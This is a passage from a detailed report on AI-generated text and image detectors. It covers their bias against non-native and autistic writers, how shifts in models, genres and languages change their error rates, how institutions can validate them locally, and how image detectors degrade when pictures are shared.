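Later studies made closer comparisons. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, took eight abstracts from each of nine journals, four by authors in English-speaking countries and four by authors elsewhere. GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a tool called DetectGPT still put the non-native group at a disadvantage, but each group had only 36 abstracts. *Who Writes What* tested detectors on essays by Asian learners and native speakers and found that both proficiency and language environment consistently affected their accuracy.

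For *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2026), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues ran 16 detectors on student essays. According to Pindrop, the company behind the study, most of the detectors flagged essays by English learners more often than those by native speakers, but the difference was usually small. Human judges showed no significant bias, although they were poor at recognizing AI text.

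These results are far from the 56-percentage-point gap in 2023, but the older figures are still cited. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review for medical educators, uses the median false positive rates from six experiments, 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones, to calculate that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused. These medians depend on which detectors the experiments used, so they can't predict a student's risk from a particular current product.

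### The companies' replies

Turnitin answered in October 2023 with a test on three public collections of student writing, ASAP, ICNALE and PELIC. For texts of at least 300 words, the company found no statistically significant difference in false positive rates between native and non-native writers. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the false positive rate was well above the company's 1% target. Turnitin had already stopped scoring submissions under 300 words.

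Pangram and GPTZero later published results on the same three collections, also using texts of at least 300 words. GPTZero used a newer edition of ASAP. Emi gives the rates for Turnitin and Pangram.

| | Non-native texts flagged | Native texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, October 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram, April 2025 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| GPTZero 5.0, November 2026 | 0 of 5,527 | 0 of 4,097 |

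Pangram also ran a larger test on learners' writing, with no minimum length, and flagged only 8 of 25,021 texts, or 0.032% (about 1 in 3,100). This rate is probably higher than the detector's general rate of 0.01%, although Emi describes it as not significantly higher. At 0.01%, a sample of this size would produce 2.5 flags on average, and it would produce eight or more only about 0.4% of the time if the texts were independent.

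GPTZero reports no false positives on 914 essays by English learners in American schools, and none on 13,461 texts by non-native writers in five other collections. The real rates could be as high as about 0.3% and 0.02%. The 914 essays come from the part of a larger collection that GPTZero kept out of training, and detectors often do better on texts from a source they have trained on. The collections contain only human writing, so they don't measure how much AI text the detector would catch at the same setting.

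Teachers' experience is harder to interpret than any of these tests. The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) describes an instructor, Hahn, who noticed that Turnitin flagged international students far more often than other students. In one case, Hahn had worked on the outline and drafts with the student, which is good evidence of a false positive. The higher flagging rate is weaker evidence, because it would also appear if international students used AI more.

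### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparing a text with its professionally edited version removes most of these confounds, because the author and subject stay the same. In August 2026, Park and colleagues published a study of 135,389 such pairs from 2018 to 2025. The writers were non-native speakers who had paid the editing company Wordvice to have native speakers revise their work. Just over half of the texts came through the company's academic editing service, and most of the rest were for university or job applications.

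Thirteen publicly available detectors scored both versions. For the 104,752 pairs from before ChatGPT, every flag counts as a false positive. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | How it works | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
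| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more documents after editing, while MAGE and RADAR flagged fewer. The effect generally grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. Since a person wrote both versions, these detectors must be responding partly to style.

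The rates are much less trustworthy than the direction of these changes. Park and colleagues converted each detector's raw output to a score from 0 to 1, using formulas with fixed constants, and flagged everything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, the formula flags any text with a perplexity below about 148. The average score for the unedited documents corresponds to a perplexity of about 21, so the formula was bound to flag nearly all of them. If the threshold had been set on human academic writing, the detector could have had a false positive rate of 1%, although it might then have caught very little AI text.

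The near-zero rate for Binoculars needs similar caution. In Binoculars, a low ratio is a sign of AI, but the printed formula gives a high ratio a high AI score. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio beforehand, they scored this detector backwards.

They argue that the choice of threshold doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions. This is true for the change in scores, but the threshold does affect the change in how many texts are flagged. A detector that already flags 100% of the originals can't flag more of the edited versions, however much their scores rise. They also report two conflicting sets of false positive rates for the same period. RADAR's rate on unedited text is 75.8% in the set used here and 88.3% in the other.

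One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited prose. The study did not include native writers, so it can't measure a gap between native and non-native writers. It also did not test Pangram, GPTZero, Turnitin or any other leading commercial detector.

The results also complicate the explanation that detectors flag learners' prose because its wording is predictable. Editing by native speakers raised the scores from detectors based on token statistics, which suggests that it made the text more predictable, whereas ChatGPT's richer vocabulary had made the TOEFL essays less predictable. Both results make sense if a small vocabulary makes learners' prose more predictable but grammatical mistakes make it less so, because language models assign them low probability. Correcting the mistakes would then increase predictability, while enriching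 the vocabulary would reduce it. The balance may vary by language, since *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native essays in Czech were less predictable than native ones.

### Reconciling the results

Recent commercial detectors may no longer wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. But Liang and colleagues found a very large gap in 2023, and some open detectors still flag most human academic prose. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different detectors on different texts at different thresholds.

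The best evidence that the detectors themselves have changed comes from the original TOEFL essays. GPTZero was one of the seven detectors tested in 2023. According to Emi, it later reported a false positive rate of 1.1% on these essays (1 of 91), and version 5.0 flagged none. Pangram also flagged none. Because the essays are the same, neither their length nor the comparison group can explain the improvement. The companies could have trained on the essays, which have been public since 2023. But Pangram says it excluded them from training, and both companies report very low false positive rates on thousands of other learners' texts.

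Training data probably account for much of the change. A classifier trained on plenty of human writing by learners can learn that simple vocabulary is not a sign of AI, whereas a fixed perplexity threshold can't adapt. Emi describes a 2024 study in which ETS, an American testing company, trained simple detectors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors used perplexity among other features and showed no bias in about 2,000 essays by non-native speakers. Perplexity seems to do less harm as one of many features in a detector trained on suitable examples.

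A detector's false positive rate also depends on its threshold. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) tested a detector on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. At its default threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 46.5% of the human texts. At a threshold that caught 90% of AI texts, it flagged none of the human texts. At that same threshold, it flagged about 0.1% of essays by learners of English and 8% of formal essays by native speakers. Formal prose was therefore a bigger problem for this detector than non-standard English, and a study using only the default threshold would not have shown this.

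Researchers could measure how much of the old gap in false positives remains by having native and non-native writers answer the same questions, in both short and long texts, and running the answers through one current commercial detector. Turnitin's results suggest that the gap would be largest in short texts. An institution that uses a free detector or scores single paragraphs therefore can't rely on the reassuring results for long essays.

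### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics say that people have wrongly accused them of using AI because their writing seems formulaic. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (July 2026), Chambers and Kelley tested whether RoBERTa, OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, makes the same mistake. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories.

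The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the other posts. The autism-forum posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five posts per thousand. After they adjusted for perplexity, sentence length and other features, the odds of an AI classification were about 50% higher for the autism-forum posts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 81%.

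Predictable wording doesn't explain the difference. Perplexity in the autism-forum posts was about the same as in the others, or slightly higher.

The study inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in, without any diagnosis. Some people who post in autism forums aren't autistic, and many autistic people post elsewhere. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing probably hides part of the real difference between the groups. Their argument would hold if the groups differed only in who wrote the posts, but they also differed in subject. The researchers removed posts that mentioned autism from the general group to keep autistic writers out of it, so the detector may have been reacting to the topic. Some posts date from as late as 2024 and could contain AI-generated text. Casual Reddit posts also may not resemble student essays.

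A result from one old detector also may not hold for current ones. GPTZero reports no false positives on 1,172 essays by students with disabilities, but gives no separate figure for autistic students. Still, the old model may be more widely used than it seems. Another free detector that Chambers and Kelley tried briefly gave exactly the same scores, so it may run OpenAI's model under a different name.

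Park and colleagues also tested OpenAI's detector, which flagged 93% of human documents in their test. The type of writing may explain some of the difference. Someone may also have misread the output. The model returns one probability for "Real" and another for "Fake", and confusing them would turn a false positive rate of 7% into 93%. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but a gap this large needs an explanation before anyone relies on either figure.

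### How to test for a difference between groups

A proper comparison starts with a separate false positive rate for each group and an interval for the difference between them. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of independent texts, an approximate 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Turnitin's rates of 1.4% and 1.3% differ by 0.1 percentage points. If Turnitin used 2,000 texts per group, the most its method allowed, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +0.8 points. This rules out a gap close to the one reported in 2023, but a detector that flagged non-native writers 50% more often than native writers could easily have produced the same result. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weaker evidence than the company needs to conclude that its detector is not biased between the groups.

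Detecting small differences between low rates requires very large samples. An evaluator needs approximately the following numbers of texts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled false positive rate.

| Rates in the two groups | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

The approximate interval above fails when there are few or no errors. An evaluator should then use an exact method, or at least report the highest rate compatible with each group's result. If one group has 10,000 texts, another has 100, and neither has any errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% in the first and about 3% in the second. *BAID* (2025), a collection of tests covering dialect, disability, age and other characteristics, warns that an average can hide large differences between subgroups. But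 dividing a sample into many subgroups leaves fewer texts in each and makes chance findings more likely. Testing 16 detectors for differences on four characteristics involves 64 comparisons, and about three of them would appear significant at the usual 5% level even if no real differences existed.

The texts should differ only in the characteristic under study and its effects on the writing. Ideally, native and non-native students of the same age answer the same questions under the same time limit, and evaluators cut the answers to the same length. Evaluators should not match the groups on vocabulary or perplexity, however. If a detector flags learners because they use common words, comparing them only with native speakers who use equally common words would hide the harm. Such a comparison can help explain a gap in false positive rates, but evaluators should measure the gap itself on the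 students' ordinary writing.

Evaluators should also measure how much AI text the detector catches at the same threshold, preferably within each group. This is harder than measuring false positives, because nobody can generate AI text that belongs to a group. *BAID* makes this point about its own AI samples, which were prompted to imitate a group's style. A more realistic sample would be text that members of each group produced with AI for a real assignment.

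### Equal false positive rates, unequal predictive values

Even if a detector has the same error rates in every group, its flags can be more likely to be correct in one group than in another. In the 2025 admissions data that Isley and colleagues analysed, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Suppose these figures are the true shares of AI users, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate per applicant in both groups.

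| Per 1,000 applicants | International | Domestic |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 693 | 386 |
| AI users flagged | 624 | 347 |
| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | 3 | 6 |
| Positive predictive value | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Share of unflagged applicants who used AI | 18.6% | 6.0% |

An honest applicant has the same 1% risk in either group. But a flag on a domestic applicant is about three and a half times as likely to be false, because AI use is less common in that group. If the university wanted flags to be equally reliable in both, it would need different false positive rates, as Bayes' rule shows when rearranged:

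false positive rate = sensitivity × P/(1 − P) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Here P is the share of AI users in the group and PPV is the positive predictive value. If sensitivity and PPV are the same for both groups, the false positive rate has to rise in proportion to the odds of AI use, P/(1 − P). In this example, an honest international applicant would face 3.6 times the risk of false accusation that an honest domestic applicant faces, because other international applicants used AI more often.

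Equal false positive rates are the more relevant standard for protecting honest writers. Predictive values still matter to a panel deciding how much weight to give a flag, but the panel can account for the difference in AI use without changing the detector. Emi points out another source of unequal risk: teachers may check non-native students more often because they trust them less. If a teacher checks twice as many essays from one group, its honest members will receive about twice as many false flags, even if the detector's error rates are the same for everyone.

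## What happens to text detectors when models, genres or languages change

A school that tests a detector in spring learns its error rates for that version of the detector, that term's assignments and the chatbots students had then. Those rates may be wrong by autumn if students have a new chatbot, the company has updated the detector, or the school wants to use it on lab reports or in a second language. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the texts a detector was built or tested on and those it is later used on.

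### Three kinds of shift

At a fixed threshold, a detector's sensitivity depends only on how it scores AI texts, and its specificity only on how it scores human texts. Changing one set of texts can therefore affect only the corresponding measure, while changing the detector can affect both.

| What changes | Examples | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI text | A new language model, or a new mixture of human and AI passages | Usually falls | Stays the same |
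| The human text | Another genre or language, shorter texts, or people picking up chatbots' phrasing | Stays the same | Often falls |
| The detector | A retrained network or a new default threshold | May rise or fall | May rise or fall |

In experiments for *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found that changes in human writing produced false positives, while changes in AI text mainly reduced the share that detectors caught.

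Human and AI writing often change at the same time. When a school moves from essays to lab reports, for example, both the students' texts and the chatbots' texts change. AI-polished essays affect a detector's specificity if the school allows polishing, and its sensitivity if the school doesn't.

### New language models

To test how well detectors work on text from new models, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dated June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite 4,000 old PNAS abstracts. Each model first reduced an abstract to its key points, then expanded them into a new abstract. They trained their own detectors on the rewrites and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts.

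A detector can work well through several releases of a company's models and then fail on the next one. Detectors trained on the version they were tested on caught almost all of its rewrites. Detectors trained on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family with downloadable weights.

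A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8. Newer models aren't necessarily harder to detect. In *LLMTrace* (2025), detection was slightly better for newer models, probably because the training data covered them better than some small, old ones. Detectors can also fail on models older than those they were trained on. Detectors trained on GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

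Nakajima and Mizuno found that vocabulary largely tracks these failures. They compared the word frequencies P and Q of two versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here D(P‖M) is the sum over all words w of P(w) × log₂[P(w)/M(w)]. The divergence is 0 if both versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Across all 253 pairs of versions, the larger the divergence, the worse a detector trained on one version tended to do on the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. An evaluator can calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's rewrites, and a large value could be an early sign that a detector needs retesting. Nobody has yet shown that the divergence predicts failures for future releases.

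Training on every version doesn't fully solve the problem. Twenty-three detectors, one for each version, wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts when a flag from any of them counted. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. Setting the 23 detectors' thresholds jointly reduced false flags to about the single detector's level, but the combination still missed one in six.

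Pangram 3.3.2, which had flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, missed many of the rewrites by calling them "fully human", from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Every model received the same abstracts and instructions, so the difference between models still needs explaining, even for readers who would accept that verdict for a rewrite of a researcher's own abstract. Timing may explain some of it. Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May 2026, and Muse-Glimmer was the last of the 23 models to appear.

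Ren and colleagues saw a similar delay earlier in the year. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Version 3.3.2 performed considerably better. However, Pangram had reported in March that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of the texts, or differences between their prompts and those Pangram trained on, might explain the disagreement. Epoch AI's style imitations showed that prompts do affect detection.

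### New genres and shorter texts

*Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026), published in *Computers & Education*, tested 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and on code. The study also found a significant bias affecting science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which it attributed to formulaic technical writing.

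Length and genre are hard to separate here, because coursework differs from a thesis in more than length. Janga and Zhan's results suggest that shortness alone would cause some of the failures. The bias against technical subjects may also not apply to every detector. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Karr and colleagues' older abstracts, including some in chemistry and computer science, though published abstracts are more polished than most coursework. The study's most alarming figure, 88% of AI text escaping detection after a mixture of editing methods, is a maximum, but the study still concludes that detectors are inadequate for high-stakes assessment.

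In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) give separate results for several genres. They tested 15 detection models from six openly available systems. Three datasets contained only human writing: 1,630 pieces of creative fiction, 5,000 persuasive essays by pupils aged 11 to 17, and 5,000 collections of posts from X, averaging 26 words. The table compares false positives on these datasets with the AI text missed in the study's seven main test sets, all at a threshold of 0.5.

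| Detector | Fiction flagged | School essays flagged | Posts flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiScope, trained on creative writing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Binoculars | 10% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using the Falcon model | 25% | 17% | 4% | 37% |
| DeTeCtive, trained on the MAGE collection | 42% | 12% | 68% | 17% |
| RADAR | 82% | 32% | 100% | 34% |

A false positive rate from one genre can be badly wrong for another. In Stowe and Patil's tests, DeTeCtive flagged about one in eight human-written essays but more than two in five human-written stories. No detector they tested both cleared more than 80% of the human texts on average and caught more than 80% of the AI texts. They didn't test commercial products, so these rates don't apply to Pangram or GPTZero.

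### Which detector is best depends on the test

Stowe and Patil drew their seven main test sets from four public benchmarks. Each of the 15 models had an AUC of 0.60 or less on at least one set, and all but one reached at least 0.82 on another. Fast-DetectGPT, using the GPT-Neo model, had an AUC of 1.00 on a set of answers to questions and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on a set of paraphrased texts, so a developer could truthfully report either figure.

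Rankings also changed with the metric. The DeTeCtive model trained on MAGE had the best average rank across the seven sets by F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (3.9 out of 15), but its average rank by AUC was 10.0. Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon came first by AUC, with an average rank of 2.1. DeTeCtive also had an advantage because three of the seven sets came from MAGE. Stowe and Patil checked that none of the test texts had been in its training data, but texts from a familiar source are usually easier to classify.

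F1 is a particularly poor basis for comparison when most of the texts in a test are AI-written. A program that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a positive predictive value equal to P, the share of AI texts. Its F1 score is therefore

2P / (1 + P)

Flagging every text as AI-written gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the texts are AI-written and 0.95 when 90% are. In Stowe and Patil's tests, flagging everything beat many of the real detectors on F1.

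Even a change of threshold can reverse a detector's rankings. At a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars ranked near the top for positive predictive value (average rank 2.6) and near the bottom for sensitivity (11.0). When Stowe and Patil instead set each detector's threshold to make its two error rates equal, Binoculars ranked first for sensitivity on every set, but its average rank for positive predictive value fell to 11.7. An institution therefore has to decide which errors matter and which texts it will judge before it can use a published ranking.

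### Human writing changes too

People's prose changes over the years, even without chatbots. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on human sentences from 2010 and later years. It wrongly labeled 14.1% of the human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. Both false positive rates are high partly because the detector judged single sentences, but the rise can't come from AI use, which was close to zero in 2020.

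The same drift can distort estimates of how common AI writing is. A widely used method based on word frequencies, again trained on 2010 text, attributed 2.3% of human sentences from 2010 to AI and 15.1% of those from 2020. Commercial detectors may be less affected. For recent abstracts, Pangram 3.3.2's estimate of AI use was close to that of a method designed to resist drift. Simpler detectors trained on 2020 text estimated an increase more than three times as large.

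If people pick up phrases from chatbots, false positives could rise further. To measure this, researchers would need recent texts that they know people wrote, and these are now scarce and expensive. A university can't tell from its own records, because a rise in flags could also mean that more students are using AI. Suppose the detector in the thousand-essay class flags 150 essays instead of 99. If its error rates haven't changed, students used AI for about 157 essays and the detector wrongly flagged about 8 others. But if AI use is still 10% and honest students now write more like chatbots, the detector has wrongly flagged 60 essays.

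Visokay and colleagues had to account for changes in detector accuracy when estimating how much of the web is AI-written. They first measured each detector's error rates on old web pages, then let sensitivity and specificity drift separately in later years. Their model could not distinguish this drift from a change in AI use in each part of the web without further assumptions. They therefore assumed that the drift in specificity was the same for all pages in a language group, and limited how large it was likely to be. The uncertainty in the final estimate better reflects possible drift as a result, but the assumptions can't be checked against the data.

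Ren and colleagues propose a detector that keeps learning from the unlabelled texts people submit. It relies on the AI texts in a batch resembling each other, even if they come from a new model. In the 2010–2020 simulation, the share of human sentences that one such detector recognised barely changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%, but this version was worse at detecting AI text. An adaptive detector would also be harder to evaluate, because its error rates could change with every batch.

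### Detectors built for English, used on Kazakh

A detector can fail completely when the language changes. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh text. The human passages came from encyclopedias, news sites, other web pages and student work, all published before ChatGPT. The AI passages came from nine language models, two of them built for Kazakh. Five of the detectors were free programs, trained on English, that a school could download and use without adjustment.

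The table shows some of the results. Ozaman set the "local" thresholds to flag 1% of a separate sample of human Kazakh passages. The sensitivity figures cover the four language models whose output was also available for training.

| Detector | Threshold | AUC | Human passages flagged | AI passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR RoBERTa, trained on English | Default | 0.292 | 81.4% | 52.2% |
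| Fakespot RoBERTa, trained on English | Default | 0.621 | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| HC3 RoBERTa, trained on English | Default | 0.499 | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars, using Gemma 4 | Local | 0.931 | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using Llama 3.2 | Local | 0.814 | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| Binoculars, using Qwen3 | Local | 0.509 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh | Default | 0.998 | 7.6% | 100% |
| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh | Local | 0.998 | 0.8% | 98.8% |

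In Ozaman's test, TMR had an AUC of 0.292, which means that a random human passage would get a higher AI score than a random AI passage about 71% of the time. HC3 never flags anything, so a school that tested it only on human writing would find no false positives and might not discover that it also misses AI text.

Recalibration means choosing a new threshold from local texts. It worked very well for mDeBERTa, a multilingual network that Ozaman trained on Kazakh, because the network already separated human and AI text almost perfectly and only the threshold was wrong. Moving the threshold cut the false positive rate from 7.6% to 0.8% with little loss of sensitivity. The eight zero-shot setups in the main comparison also kept their false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4% on new human passages, but the best of them missed half the AI text, and most of the others missed more than 80%.

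A new threshold can't improve a detector's AUC, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. With local thresholds, none of the five English-trained detectors caught more than 1.3% of AI passages. Four of them flagged 1.6–2.5% of human passages, a slightly higher rate than for AI passages.

Recalibration can also hide a weakness against unfamiliar models. mDeBERTa detected 85.9% of passages by KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan that was not represented in the detector's training data, at its default threshold, but 47.1% at the local threshold. Recalibration also did not help with Kazakh text converted to the new Latin alphabet, where mDeBERTa detected none of the AI passages. Converting the text back to Cyrillic before scoring raised the detection rate to 99%, so changing how a school prepares its texts can sometimes help when recalibration does not.

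The local sample has to be large and suitable. Ozaman set mDeBERTa's threshold for a 1% false positive rate using 391 human passages, so only about four could score above it. With so few, the true rate could by chance be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%, whereas 2,500 passages would narrow the range to roughly 0.7% to 1.5%. The 391 passages also included no student work. When Ozaman, a native speaker, read 52 passages from the finished human collection, only 33 were sound. Most of the rest were broken, cut off or apparently machine-translated, so the false positive rates may not match those for students' own writing.

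### When the detector changes

Companies retrain detectors to keep up with new models, and an update that raises sensitivity can lower specificity. Ozaman retrained mDeBERTa with output from KazLLM and another Kazakh model. At local thresholds, the retrained detector caught 76.5% of KazLLM's passages, up from 47.1%. But at the default threshold, it wrongly flagged 82.2% of 50-word human excerpts, up from 24.4%. The Kazakh models tend to write short passages, and the detector had apparently learned to treat short text as evidence of AI.

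Users may not notice when a detector is updated. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a page of release notes, describes a change on 5 May 2026 to the model that checks Spanish texts. Users did not have to change any settings, and the report looked the same. Old reports keep their scores unless someone resubmits the work. Two students who handed in similar Spanish essays in April and June could therefore have received different scores because the model had changed. A misconduct panel that resubmits an April essay in June is using a different index test from the one that produced the flag.

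Published evaluations go out of date for the same reason. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, days before Nakajima and Mizuno published their results for it. Their figures are still good evidence that sensitivity can vary greatly between language models, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out which models' text the current version misses.

### Checking a detector locally

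Medicine has routines for all these problems. In external validation, researchers test a diagnostic model on patients from hospitals that had no part in developing it. Before using a new test on patients, a laboratory verifies that the test reaches the manufacturer's stated performance on the laboratory's own equipment. Before switching to a new batch of a chemical, laboratories also commonly run the same stored patient samples with the old and new batches, so that differences between patients can't explain a change in results.

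Old human texts can serve as stored samples. A university could take 3,000 essays written before November 2022, covering the subjects, lengths and languages it intends to check. It would run them through the detector before first using it and record each score with the detector's version, the settings and the date. It would then rerun the same essays after every announced update, and at least once a term in case the company changed the detector unannounced. If the files and settings are the same, a clear change in the results must come from the detector.

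Because the essays are the same each time, the university can see which verdicts changed. Suppose the old version flags 10 of the 3,000 and the new version flags 25, including 8 of the original 10. The update has cleared 2 essays and added 17 false flags. If the two versions were equally strict, each of the 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 updates. The university should then raise the threshold or stop using the detector until it has investigated. If it raises the threshold, it also has to check how much AI text the detector still catches.

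For that, the university needs a second set of texts, written by AI for the same assignments. When students start using a new model, the university adds essays from that model and keeps the older ones, because updating a detector can also make it worse at recognizing text from earlier models.

The university can't use the old essays to tell whether students now write differently. It could collect new essays each year, written under supervision and without access to AI. One year's sample would probably be too small to confirm a low false positive rate. Pooling several years of samples would help, but it would also make a recent change harder to see.

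Sending student work to an outside company also effectively shares any student information in the text, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky, so a university should first remove names and check that it has the right to use the essays. The company might train later versions of its detector on the essays, which would make those versions look more accurate than they are. To help detect this, the university could hold back some essays and test the detector on them only when results on the main set show a surprising improvement.

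## Testing image detectors on pictures as they circulate

Unlike copied text, a picture usually changes as people share it. By the time a news editor receives a photograph from social media, several programs may have resized and compressed it. A detector's error rates measured on original files can therefore be badly wrong for shared copies.

### What image detectors pick up

Many image generators, including the Stable Diffusion family, first compose a picture in a compressed form. A network called a decoder then expands it into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and the other half compresses pictures. A generated picture barely changes when passed through the same autoencoder because it already came out of that decoder, whereas a photograph changes more.

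Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured this change with DINOv3, a large vision model that converts a picture into a list of numbers. The score is

−log(1 − cos(a, b))

Here a is the list for the picture, b is the list for its autoencoder copy, and cos(a, b) measures their similarity, with a maximum of 1. A high score means that the copy hardly differs from the picture, which suggests that AI generated the picture.

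The trace is specific to one decoder. At a 5% false positive rate, tests using the right decoder detected 94–100% of pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, while tests using near-identical decoders detected 7–42%. The official release of one version, SDXL, contains two autoencoders whose weights differ only slightly. Tests using one of them detected 7% of the SDXL pictures in a test set, while tests using the other detected all of them.

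Other detectors look for frequency patterns. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to detail that alternates from pixel to pixel. When a decoder enlarges a picture, it leaves regular patterns that show up as peaks at particular frequencies. A detector can search for those peaks, or learn the usual frequencies of photographs and flag pictures that don't fit.

Many recent detectors instead give the picture to a large vision model and train a small classifier on the numbers it outputs. The model's final layers represent the content and general appearance of a picture more than its fine texture, and this information survives copying better. In Pandey's tests, one resize and re-save, or a mild blur, lowered the sensitivity of the trained autoencoder-trace detectors by 19–27 percentage points. The sensitivity of a detector that used DINOv3's final layer fell by at most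 8 points.

### From the camera to the editor

Suppose a bystander photographs a burning building and posts the picture. The platform shrinks and compresses it, another user posts a screenshot, and an editor crops the screenshot to remove the buttons and captions.

Shrinking a picture can erase a generator's traces by merging neighbouring pixels. For example, if the generator left alternating lighter and darker pixels, halving the picture's width averages each light pixel with a dark one, and the pattern disappears. When Pandey shrank Midjourney's pictures from 1,024 to 256 pixels, the AUC of the autoencoder score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Enlarging a photograph can create a false trace, because software calculates the extra pixels from their neighbours, which leaves a regular pattern.

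JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies and rounds the results. This mostly removes fine detail, including any generator traces in it. It also makes photographs smoother, and an autoencoder reproduces smooth pictures easily, so some detectors mistake compressed photographs for generated pictures. AEROBLADE, which flags pictures that an autoencoder reproduces closely, wrongly flagged 48% of photographs that Pandey had slightly blurred and re-saved, at a threshold that should have given a false positive rate of 5%.

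Developers can reduce this problem by including blurred photographs, labelled as real, in the training data. When Pandey left them out, one detector's detection rate for AI pictures rose by 8.6 percentage points, but its false positive rate on degraded photographs rose from 4.0% to 39.9%.

A screenshot saves a picture at the size shown on the screen, adds whatever surrounds it, and discards the original file's metadata. In March 2026, an account on X claimed that a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran was fabricated. Its evidence included Error Level Analysis, a method that compresses a picture again and maps how much each area changes. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons. Compression from Instagram and the screenshot is not evidence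 of how the original was made. In a reply quoted in TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, the newspaper named the photographer and the date and blamed the use of a reposted copy.

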